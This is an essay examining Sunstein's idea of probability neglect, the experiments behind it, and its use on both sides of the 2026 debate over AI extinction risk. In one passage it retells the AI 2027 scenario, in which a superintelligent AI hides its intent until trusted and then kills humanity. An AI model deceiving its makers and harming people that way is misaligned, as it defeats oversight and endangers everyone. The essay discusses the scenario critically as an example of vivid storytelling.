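# Sunstein's probability neglect and the fear of AI catastrophe

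## What Sunstein claimed and what the experiments show

Probability neglect is the tendency to give little or no weight to how likely an outcome is, especially when the outcome arouses strong emotion. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, introduced the term in 2002 when writing about hazards such as arsenic in drinking water, anthrax and abandoned waste dumps. People who argue about AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or harm on a comparable scale caused by advanced AI, now use the idea in opposite ways. Some dismiss the fear of such a catastrophe as panic over a remote possibility. Others use the same psychology to explain why people do so little about a danger that many say they believe in. Writers on both sides often make the argument without mentioning Sunstein. Both arguments depend on a fairly small set of experiments, and the results are more mixed than the word "neglect"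 suggests.

Sunstein wrote *Probability Neglect* (2002) in response to public fear in the months after the September 11 attacks, when anthrax letters killed a handful of Americans. The essay opens with a newspaper's account of people giving up air travel, buying gas masks and rushing to get Cipro, an antibiotic that most experts thought unnecessary. Sunstein argued that under intense emotion "people tend to focus on the adverse outcome, not on its likelihood". As a lawyer, he was most concerned with how this affects government. He argued that frightened voters demand regulation against harms that will almost certainly never happen, and that officials supply it.

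Sunstein's thesis is milder than the term "probability neglect" implies. He writes that large variations in probability "can, and often do, make a difference," but argues that they make far less difference than they should when emotions run high. He also expects people to neglect probability less when they can see what they lose by being cautious. One study he cites found that frequent flyers would give up less money and less waiting time than other people to reduce a small risk of an air disaster.

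On the standard account, a person's willingness to pay (the most they say they would pay to remove or reduce a risk) should rise roughly in proportion to the risk, at least while the risk is small. Sunstein's example is a 1/1,000 risk of losing $900. The expected loss is 90 cents, so someone who pays $100 to remove the risk is extraordinarily cautious, but the theory allows for cautious people. If the risk is only 1/100,000, the expected loss falls to just under one cent, and the same person should pay perhaps a dollar or two. If they still offer $100, they are ignoring a hundredfold difference in risk, which caution can't explain.

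### Errors that look alike

Someone who refuses to fly after a plane crash may be overestimating the risk because the crash is fresh in their mind. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic, which means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *The Laws of Fear*, a review essay on the psychologist Paul Slovic, Sunstein (2001) describes Slovic's finding that people overestimate deaths from tornadoes, botulism and homicide and underestimate deaths from stroke, asthma and diabetes. People who make this mistake are considering probability but misjudging it.

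Sunstein describes people who accept that the statistical risk of flying is exceedingly small but take the train anyway. This is probability neglect, and better statistics are unlikely to correct it. People also make the opposite mistake of treating a small probability as zero and ignoring the danger altogether.

Sunstein distinguishes probability neglect from the availability heuristic. A vivid image can make an event seem more probable, or it can make the probability seem irrelevant. He concedes that in practice it will often be hard to know which is happening, as his later examples show. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A presidential commission expected the leak to cause less than one case of cancer, yet the United States started no new nuclear plants for 30 years. *The China Syndrome*,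 a film about a narrowly averted reactor disaster, came out the same month, and Zeckhauser and Sunstein say it made a catastrophe easy to imagine and therefore seem likelier. Although their paper is about probability neglect, this explanation relies on the availability heuristic. Most historical cases are similarly ambiguous because nobody recorded what odds the frightened people had in mind. An experimenter can avoid this problem by telling people the odds.

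### The shock and the arsenic

Sunstein thought the clearest demonstration of probability neglect came from a 2001 paper by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people to imagine taking part in an experiment with some chance of a short, painful but not dangerous electric shock, and to say what they would pay to avoid it. Other participants imagined a chance of a $20 penalty. For the penalty, the median offer was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For the shock, the median offers were $7 and $10. The shock is an affect-rich outcome, meaning that just thinking about it arouses strong feeling, and a 99-fold increase in its probability raised the median offer by less than half.

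Zeckhauser and Sunstein report in a footnote that the median offer to avoid a shock that was certain was $19.86. Raising the chance of a shock from 99% to 100% therefore roughly doubled the median offer, while raising it from 1% to 99% added $3. People took some account of probability, since they cared whether the shock was possible and whether it was certain, but they hardly distinguished between the chances in between.

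Sunstein then ran his own experiment, in which he randomly assigned 83 Chicago law students to four groups. Each student stated the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water by ticking one of seven amounts from $0 to "$800 or more". The risk was 1 in 1,000,000 for two groups and 1 in 100,000 for the other two. At each risk level, one group read a plain question and the other read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and would eat away at the internal organs. In 2008 Sunstein and the Harvard economist Richard Zeckhauser repeated the experiment with 67 Harvard law students.

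| Students and description | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000: mean (median) | Risk of 1 in 100,000: mean (median) | Rise in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, plain | $71.25 ($25) | $194.44 ($100) | 173% |
| Chicago, vivid | $132.95 ($100) | $241.30 ($100) | 81% |
| Harvard, plain | $59.21 ($25) | $241.25 ($100) | 307% |
| Harvard, vivid | $211.67 ($200) | $250 ($100) | 18% |

Under the standard theory, people should pay about ten times as much when the risk is ten times as high. None of the increases in the table comes close to that. In Chicago, the mean payment for the plain and vivid groups combined rose by 113%, a statistically significant increase, so people do respond to probability, but weakly.

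The Chicago data offer only weak evidence that emotion further weakens the response to probability. The rise was smaller with the vivid description (81%) than without it (173%), as Sunstein had predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant. He acknowledges this but still calls the result "highly suggestive", which seems generous. In dollars the two rises were nearly equal, about $108 and $123. The percentages differ mostly because the students who read the vivid description started from a higher figure.

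The Harvard run supported the thesis more strongly. The groups given plain descriptions offered much more to avoid the larger risk than the smaller one, while the groups given vivid descriptions did not. This contrast was highly significant, though each group had only 13 to 20 people. The gruesome wording raised the mean offer for the smaller risk from $59 to $212 but barely changed the offer for the larger one. This was the result that reached the popular press. Reason's *Fear Factor* (2011), a short magazine item, reported that students would pay four times more to avoid a one-in-a-million risk after hearing an emotional story about cancer.

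*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011), the journal version of the work, reports in its abstract that willingness to pay "did not vary" despite the tenfold difference in risk when the cancer was described vividly. That fairly describes the statistical test in the Harvard experiment, although the median fell as the risk rose. It also fits the Chicago medians, which were both $100, but not the means, one of which was nearly double the other. The Chicago medians are weak evidence because the answer sheet offered few amounts to choose from, and Sunstein himself had warned against relying on them. The abstract therefore states a stronger result than the two experiments together support.

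Some of this flatness can be explained without emotion. Most people have no feel for the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and each student saw only one of the two figures. Sunstein cites work by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues in which people offered about the same insurance premium against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000, even though the question described nothing gruesome. A flat response to such small probabilities is therefore not evidence about emotion. The relevant evidence is the contrast between responses to plain and vivid descriptions, which was clear at Harvard and unclear at Chicago. The shock experiment does not have this problem, because people can easily tell 1% from 99%.

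A deeper objection is that people may be paying for something other than safety. Dread is itself unpleasant, and may be about as unpleasant at 1% as at 99%. Sunstein reports experiments in which people waited for a possible shock, and their bodily arousal changed with its stated intensity but not with its probability. If part of the $7 is for escaping the wait, paying nearly as much at 1% as at 99% is not a mistake. Outrage raises a similar difficulty. In a study by Peter Sandman and colleagues, people reacted the same way to a nuclear waste risk of 1 in 1,000,000 as to one of 1 in 100,000, and outrage made about as much difference as a 4,000-fold change in risk. Zeckhauser and Sunstein admit that people may have wanted compensation for the outrage itself, whatever the odds.

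Zeckhauser and Sunstein tried to measure dread by asking the same class of Harvard students how much money they would demand to accept a shock, under rules that would have led to real payments and shocks. Some students faced a certain shock and others a 1% chance of one, either straight after class or a year later. The researchers expected students to demand more if they had to wait a year, but the delay made no significant difference, which is weak evidence against the idea that people were asking to be paid for their anxiety. The probability made no significant difference either. For a shock that day, the median demand was $50 whether the shock was certain or had a 1% chance. With groups of 12 to 23 people, a few of whom asked for enormous sums, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, though it was less likely to miss the hundredfold effect that the standard theory predicts.

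### Ignoring probability or weighing it less

Psychologists in Basel and Berlin later studied how people use the probabilities they are given. *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) introduced their method, which begins by asking each person what they would pay to avoid various side effects of a medicine. Suppose someone would pay 15 Swiss francs to avoid fever and 20 to avoid diarrhoea. They then choose between a drug with a 15% chance of causing fever and one with a 10% chance of causing diarrhoea, and separately between a 15% chance of losing 15 francs and a 10% chance of losing 20. By the person's own valuations, the drug choice and the money choice are the same.

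Multiplying it out gives expected losses of 2.25 and 2 francs, so the second option is slightly better in both cases. A person who ignores probability will pick the first, because fever is less bad than diarrhoea. They are following what decision theorists call the maximin rule: choose the option whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. (These psychologists call it minimax.)

In the first study, 40 students reversed their preference between the two versions 46% of the time. In the third study, of 96 students, the maximin rule best fitted the choices of 76% when side effects were at stake and 21% when money was. A smaller "affect gap" also appeared in a study of pleasant outcomes, where students chose between chances of winning hotel amenities.

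In the third study, Pachur and colleagues also hid the outcomes and probabilities behind boxes on a screen and counted how often students opened each. When money was at stake, students opened both equally often, about 5.5 times each per problem. When side effects were at stake, they opened outcomes 4.5 times and probabilities 4.0 times, a real but modest shift. Even the students whose choices fitted the maximin rule, which ignores probabilities, looked up the probabilities at least four times per problem on average.

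Or perhaps they used the probabilities in a distorted form. Rottenstreich and Hsee had explained their own results this way, with the help of prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. On that account people do multiply outcomes by probabilities, but they bend the probabilities first. Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, tested this view directly against Sunstein's. They gave 82 students 44 pairs of matched problems and turned each probability p into a decision weight with the formula

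w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

Here γ measures sensitivity to probability, and δ raises or lowers the whole curve. When γ is 0, every probability strictly between 0 and 1 gets the same weight. When γ and δ are both 1, the weight equals the probability. The average γ was 0.49 for money and 0.34 for side effects, so sensitivity was lower for side effects but still above zero.

The average δ, however, rose from 1.72 to 5.58, and the two changes together greatly increase the weight given to small chances. With the averages for money, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 0.15 and a 99% chance about 0.94. With the averages for side effects, the weights are about 0.54 and 0.96, so a 1% chance of a side effect counts for more than half as much as a certain one. The students differed a great deal, but these averages show why the dispute is hard to settle from behaviour, because someone who distorts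 probabilities this much will act much like someone who ignores them.

Suter and colleagues therefore asked which account fitted each person better. For money, prospect theory described 95% of the students and the maximin rule described none. For side effects, in the group that saw no prices next to them, the maximin rule described 31%, prospect theory 29%, and neither model the other 40%. They conclude that affect-rich outcomes bring on probability neglect "in some people (but not everybody)". Other psychologists had objected that people cannot easily do the calculation for side effects, because these are described in words while money is given in figures. Suter and colleagues tested this by showing each student's own price beside the side effect, which made no significant difference to the choices.

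More recent work has found the same gap. Philips, Pachur and colleagues, in *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*, studied 153 Belgian students and found that about 61% chose the medicine whose side effect upset them least, regardless of the odds. When only money was at stake, more than 80% chose by expected value. The researchers had suspected that strong feeling leaves people too little mental capacity for the arithmetic. If so, time pressure should have led more of them to ignore the odds, but the share was the same with and without it. The researchers speculate that people may instead be trying to avoid regret, in which case giving them longer to think will not help much.

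When an outcome arouses strong feeling, some people choose as if its probability did not matter, others give probability less weight than they would if only money were at stake, and many follow no rule that the researchers could identify. It is uncertain how far these findings apply outside the laboratory. The participants were students making hypothetical choices, the worst outcome listed was memory loss, and the experimenters always supplied exact odds. Thorsten Pachur also co-wrote all three papers, so they are not independent of one another.

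FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only one attempt to replicate Rottenstreich and Hsee's work, and it failed. The attempt, part of Klein, Vianello and colleagues' large project *Many Labs 2* (2018), repeated a companion experiment in which people chose between cash and a kiss from a favourite film star. The theory predicts that the kiss becomes more appealing when both prizes are unlikely, but the replication found a very small effect in the opposite direction. This weakens the general theory that feelings distort how people weigh probabilities, at least for pleasant outcomes. It doesn't change the evidence for the shock result, which has no replication in the atlas.

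Sunstein later developed the idea in *Laws of Fear* (2005), which criticized the precautionary principle, the rule that regulators should act against a possible harm before anyone has proved it. He argued that precautions carry risks of their own, so a strict version of the principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. In his view, it seems to give guidance only because people focus on some dangers and overlook others, partly because of probability neglect. He did leave room for special caution against catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability.

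## The case that fear of AI catastrophe is a panic

A critic could use Sunstein's thesis to argue against the fear of AI as follows. Human extinction is the worst outcome most people can imagine. They usually encounter it as a story, with scenes and a date, and it absorbs them so much that they stop asking how likely the ending is. They then demand that governments slow or ban a technology that might have cured diseases, and they would demand much the same if the chance of disaster were a hundred times smaller. The argument depends most on this last claim, because without it the critic is only saying that people overestimate the danger.

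Critics of AI alarm tend to make parts of this argument in their own terms. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* accuses some campaigners of scare tactics that "crowd out reasoned deliberation about the future of AI", and blames news coverage for fuelling the panic. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* calls extinction an "emotive issue" and "an extremely unlikely scenario". On regulation, the political writer Michael Lind (2026) argues in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with any threat from AI, and that comprehensive new rules would treat many different tools as one thing.

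*Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) gives the panic argument a general premise, that "most high-consequence negative events have tiny probabilities". Overreaction to such events does harm, and Sunstein and Zeckhauser mention people who drive because they are afraid to fly and children who miss Halloween because of extremely rare razor-blade incidents. In those cases anyone can count the past incidents. The two sides dispute whether AI catastrophe is also a remote danger, so the panic argument can't assume that it is.

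It isn't a mistake, either, to worry more about an outcome because it is so bad. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to worry more about climate change than about AI, and says he doesn't know how worried he should be. But in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) calculates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. He is multiplying the probability by the stakes, which frightened people supposedly fail to do. With stakes this large, even a small risk can justify great expense, so a critic has to show more than that people want to spend heavily on something improbable.

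It isn't even clear that the prospect of extinction frightens people as much as the argument requires. Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, starts from the same public warnings and finds it odd that people react to them so mildly.

### A vivid story

The "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a clear example of an affect-rich account of AI catastrophe. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander co-wrote the forecast. In this ending, a superintelligent AI waits until its makers believe they have made it safe. It delivers cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, and covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it decides people are in the way. It silently spreads biological weapons through major cities and sets them off with a chemical spray, then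 sends drones after the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

Details like the drones make a story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. If a scenario needs ten things to happen, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1980s that people often rate a detailed story as more probable than a barer version of the same event. A reader of *AI 2027* could easily overestimate the odds of its scenario for that reason.

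A reader who finishes the scenario with an inflated estimate, such as a 50% chance of extinction, hasn't neglected probability, though. The improbable details also matter less than they seem to, because the chance of extinction is the combined chance of every route to it. Someone can think the chemical spray absurd and still worry about the overall chance of extinction.

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker opens his long essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) by quoting this killing scene under the heading "Really? Really?" Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, which, Pinker remarks, makes it more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. Pinker invites the reader to find the scene ridiculous and the number too high. He doesn't mention Sunstein or the power of vivid stories to distort judgment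 in this opening.

The essay was the latest exchange in a quarrel that had begun on social media. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on 20 September 2026. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, saying that debates reward showmanship, but repeated his view that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". His main example was an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and uses human bodies as raw material.

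*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) quotes the first of four arguments from Pinker's letter. Pinker argues that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a quantity of power and extrapolate it from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks real intelligent systems solve some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of the human level. He also says that the models that translate best tend to write the best sonnets, which suggests that their abilities rise together.

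The two men disagree about how machines work and so about how likely a catastrophe is, and neither needs a theory of emotion to make his case. Pinker comes closer to one in an earlier passage, which Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces. He says there that discussions of the threat are cut off from sources of knowledge "outside the theater of the imagination". But he blames chains of abstract reasoning that add "one dubious assumption after another", and reasoning too long from weak premises is a different fault from being too frightened to reason about odds.

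*A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* quotes Pinker's worry, from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, that a "drumbeat of doom" breeds fatalism. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most people who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that they should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love. If he is right, frightening forecasts may lead people to ask their governments for less rather than to demand rules.

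### The odds in the warning

The strongest evidence for the panic argument came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Coxon's post drew over 110 million views and "an online panic erupted". Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was arranging a briefing for other senators. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded with a post telling people not to worry about extinction by 2030. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus defends Coxon against personal attacks but says that a constant focus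 on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made matters worse.

Fear, publicity and a proposed ban arrived within days of each other, much as Sunstein would predict. But the probability in Hubinger's warning was high. Axios compares it to Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. Almost nobody would accept that risk in an aircraft, and refusing to fly on it would be sensible. To show that the public was neglecting probability, a critic would need evidence that a 0.1% figure would have caused the same alarm. There is no such evidence from the September episode, because the figures in circulation were all around 10% or higher.

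Critics who think the fear is excessive would do better to argue that Hubinger's number is too high. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project involving Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for testing expert predictions, in which AI systems do the forecasting. They put the chance that AI will kill roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. These odds are much lower than those Hubinger gives for extinction, even though a billion deaths would be a far less terrible outcome. Whoever is right, both sides are arguing about likelihood.

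*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) supports the same conclusion. The study used several language models to break down the arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides differed mainly over forecasts and over cause and effect. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who isn't worried, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree over such things as how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. However, the study covered only the reasons guests expressed, and someone driven by dread can still give a forecast when asked.

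A more careful critic could therefore say that the number itself comes from the fear. Pinker seems to think so. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in Rand's voice, quotes him as calling Alexander's odds "moods with decimal points". If so, stating a probability doesn't prove that someone has thought about probability. This overlaps with the separate objection that nobody has any basis for such figures. It also applies to both sides, since confidence that nothing will go wrong can also reflect a mood.

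### How fear spreads

Bryan Cantrill, a computer engineer, wrote the fullest account of the September episode as contagion. The Observation Deck's *The contagion of fear* (2026) begins with a prank from his first year at university, when he and some friends ran into a crowded computer lab and shouted that a virus was spreading and everyone must eject their disks. Students screamed, pulled out cables and lost term papers in the week before finals. When the pranksters confessed, some students refused to believe them.

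Cantrill thinks Coxon and Hubinger have done something similar on a larger scale. He argues that the public has to trust experts, that fear spreads faster than the evidence that might correct it, and that soon "the sheer number of frightened experts becomes its own kind of evidence". He doesn't mention Sunstein, who had helped describe this mechanism long before.

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein 2007), first published in 1999, explains how repetition can make a fear seem plausible. The process usually starts with a striking event. People who know little about the danger see others taking it seriously and reasonably infer that the fear has some basis, which the economist Timur Kuran and Sunstein call an informational cascade. In a reputational cascade, people join in or keep their doubts to themselves because they want approval. Through the availability heuristic,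 each new voice makes the danger seem more likely, so more people speak up. Activists, companies and officials who understand the process, whom Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs, can set it off on purpose.

Much of this fits September 2026. There was a striking event, and perhaps two. Harford suggests that the warning drew a strong reaction because it followed an AI-powered hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some critics also think they know who the entrepreneurs are. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the AI industry.

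Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that charge by pointing out that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, before the company existed and before he worked in technology. To show that researchers outside the companies are worried too, Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

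This survey makes it harder to fit AI into Sunstein's pattern. In his main examples, such as the rush for Cipro and the accident at Three Mile Island, calm experts face a frightened public. Based on that picture, Kuran and Sunstein propose to shield civil servants from public pressure and to give everyone access to a scientific database of risks. If a large share of AI specialists are alarmed, a shielded civil servant who consulted them might become more worried.

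The researchers' answers don't support Hubinger's figure. The survey question covered permanent disempowerment as well as death, while Hubinger was speaking only of extinction within ten years. Answers also vary from survey to survey. When Grace's team asked a similar question in 2023, the median answer was 5%.

Cantrill also responds to the survey, pointing out that neither Coxon nor most people who build AI models are experts on biological weapons, critical infrastructure or extinction. He argues that building things takes more than intelligence and that AI can act on the physical world only through systems that people have engineered and control. Experts can also adopt fears from one another. Kuran and Sunstein allow for local cascades that stay within one group, though they expect people with good information of their own to resist them. Amodei's early worries show that he did not invent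 the danger to sell a product, but he was voicing them in conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the idea, which is also consistent with a local cascade.

Even if a critic could prove that there had been a cascade, the fear might still be justified. If there had been a real virus in Cantrill's computer lab, the screaming students would have been right to eject their disks. Kuran and Sunstein say that campaigns of this kind often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, and their list of cascades includes the struggle for black civil rights. But a cascade does make widespread agreement weaker evidence. If a thousand people believe something because ten others did, their agreement adds little to that of the original ten, whose reasons someone still has to examine.

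### Errors and values

Psychologists have long disputed whether public fear is an error. Paul Slovic argued that ordinary people mean more by "risk" than the expected number of deaths. They also care whether a danger is involuntary, whether anyone can control it, whether it might kill many people at once and whether it threatens future generations. Experts who count only deaths will mistake these other concerns for irrationality.

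Slovic pressed the point with Dan Kahan, Donald Braman and John Gastil in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review of Sunstein's *Laws of Fear*. They argued that people's views of a danger reflect their vision of a good society, for instance how much they trust markets or authority. If so, letting insulated experts decide overrides citizens' values in the name of correcting their mistakes. Sunstein answered in *Misfearing* (2006) that culture often works through the errors he had described, because people adopt their group's factual beliefs and interpret facts according to their politics. He argued that a democracy should respect its citizens' values but needn't act on their factual mistakes.

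Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives" contains both a factual claim and a moral one. The size of the gamble is a factual question. Whether a few companies may gamble with other people's lives without asking them is a moral question, and someone could object just as strongly to a 1% risk as to a 10% risk. In an experiment like the arsenic one, that person's answers would look like probability neglect. Sunstein's reply works well against the people in the podcast study, who differed mostly over forecasts and causes, but less well against members of the public who are angry that nobody asked for their consent.

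### What researchers have measured

Few participants in this argument offer data on how people respond to warnings about AI, but one small study comes from a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 audience members gave before and after the event. Each chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded.

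The median answer rose by one range, from one with a midpoint of 50% to one with a midpoint of 70%, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) didn't change their answer. Estimates changed most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, of whom 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it.

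The listeners stated a higher probability after the talk, so the result isn't evidence that they ignored probability. A critic could still see it as a frightening message persuading the people least able to judge it. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk about everyone dying, there was no comparison group, and the speaker co-wrote the study.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested another part of the panic argument, the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025) reports three survey experiments in which 10,800 participants read different headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which still worried them more. This is evidence against the distraction claim, but it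 leaves open whether the same headlines make people less sensitive to how likely a catastrophe is.

A researcher could find out by adapting Sunstein's arsenic experiment. Some participants would read one plain sentence giving the chance that AI will cause human extinction this century, and others would read a vivid passage, like the end of *AI 2027*, that gives the same odds. Half of each group would see a chance of 1 in 1,000 and half a chance of 1 in 100. People can tell these figures apart more easily than the tiny risks in the arsenic study. All participants would then say how much extra tax they would pay each year to remove the risk. If people neglect probability when a risk is described vividly, the tenfold difference should matter less to those who read the vivid passage.

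The design has weaknesses that the original did not. "Everyone dies" is hardly neutral even when stated plainly, so the two descriptions may not differ enough in emotional force. Some participants might offer all they can afford at 1 in 1,000 and have nothing to add at 1 in 100. A researcher could reduce that problem by asking about a programme that removes only a small part of the risk. Many participants will also have heard Hubinger's figure and won't believe the one on the page, so the researcher should ask them afterwards what they think the chance is. Higher estimates from those who read the vivid passage would show that it had changed their view of the odds. Participants are neglecting probability if their estimates follow the figures on the page but their offers don't.

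## The case that the same psychology explains inaction on AI

Most of the 2002 essay is about people who worry too much, but Sunstein also writes that people who neglect probability "may also treat some risks as if they were nonexistent", even when the chance of harm over a lifetime is far from trivial. People who think the world is doing too little about AI can use this remark to argue that the public and its leaders have heard that AI might kill everyone, but treat the chance as zero and carry on as before.

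### Safe or unsafe

Sunstein suggests that people rarely place a risk on a scale and instead ask only whether they are safe or not. He cites experiments by Gary McClelland and colleagues on insurance against unlikely losses, in which the responses had two peaks. People offered little or nothing for insurance when the probability of a loss was below a certain threshold, and far more than the expected loss when it was above. A slight increase in risk could therefore greatly increase what people were willing to pay.

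In another study Sunstein cites, researchers told people that the chance of being killed in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, and 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. That is one chance in four million. Over about 40,000 trips, or two a day for 55 years, the chance adds up to about 1%, which is a large risk to accept to save a second or two per trip.

Sunstein doesn't think it's foolish for a person to ignore a very small risk, since people lack the information to make fine distinctions. Governments are in a different position. If 200 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of harm, any one of them can reasonably forget about it, but about 400 will be harmed.

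The arithmetic is similar for AI catastrophe, and a 1 in 500,000 chance that AI kills all eight billion people comes to 16,000 expected deaths. But Sunstein's example has 400 actual victims, and their families and the newspapers remind everyone else that the risk was never zero. A small risk of extinction will almost certainly produce no victims, so nothing happens to correct the people who rounded it down to zero.

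Sunstein describes another habit that may reduce support for AI safety measures. People care much more about cutting a risk from 1% to zero than from 4% to 3%, because only the first cut makes them "safe". Few AI safety proposals can promise to remove the danger completely.

### A danger nobody remembers

Wiggins, who writes about the psychology of investing, asks readers to imagine a new kind of nuclear power that is cheap and abundant but has a 10% chance of killing all human life within 50 years. He thinks most people would hold off. Yet Hubinger put the risk from AI at least that high over a single decade, and development continued rapidly. Wiggins thinks people react differently because they judge risks by how they feel. The word "nuclear" brings to mind bombs and meltdowns, while AI seems like something that makes everyday life a little easier. He expects quoting probabilities to change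 little until AI causes harm that people notice in their own lives, such as a long power cut.

Wiggins doesn't mention Sunstein, and he deliberately leaves aside whether 10% is a reasonable estimate, which weakens the comparison. In his thought experiment the reader knows the 10% is true, whereas the public heard Hubinger's figure from one researcher and could doubt it. Wiggins concedes that some people are calm because they find the claims preposterous, which means they have considered the probability and rejected it.

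Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related argument in 2008, in a chapter called *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgement of Global Risks*. He relied on the availability heuristic. People who have lived through small floods tend to treat the worst one they remember as the worst possible, and they may discount extinction because nobody remembers one. He also discussed scope neglect, which means responding too little to the size of a harm. In one study, people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If he is right, eight billion deaths may not feel much worse than a few million, and people are neglecting the size of the harm, whatever they think of its probability.

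The philosopher Huw Price criticises commentators rather than the public. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he objects to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and attend to present harms. His rule is that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they examine many healthy people with chest pain to avoid missing a heart attack.

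Price argues that the two sides therefore carry different burdens of proof. Someone who raises the alarm needs only enough evidence to show that the danger is worth examining, while someone who wants to drop the subject has to be extremely confident. His rough standard is commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per ten million flights. He says a technology that might end the species should be at least that safe. He doubts that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise to be so sure. Confident institutions have been badly wrong before. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100, and *Challenger* exploded in 1986.

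Price doesn't name Sunstein either, and the editors may have considered the probability and judged it tiny rather than neglected it. His argument is strongest against people who dismiss the risk as unlikely without saying how unlikely. It is weaker as a guide to policy, because a probability threshold low enough to justify precautions against AI catastrophe would also justify them against many other imagined disasters, and all those precautions would carry risks of their own.

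### Dividing money among disasters

One experiment has tested how people use probabilities when the harm is extinction itself. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, analysed the choices of 2,072 Americans who imagined running an organisation that tries to prevent human extinction. Each had $100 million to divide among three unnamed disasters. They learnt how likely each disaster was and how far the whole budget would reduce its probability, and their goal was to avoid all three. The chance of doing so is

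S = (s₁ + a₁v₁)(s₂ + a₂v₂)(s₃ + a₃v₃)

where s is the chance of surviving a disaster if nobody spends anything on it, v is the share of the budget it receives, and a is the improvement that the whole budget would buy.

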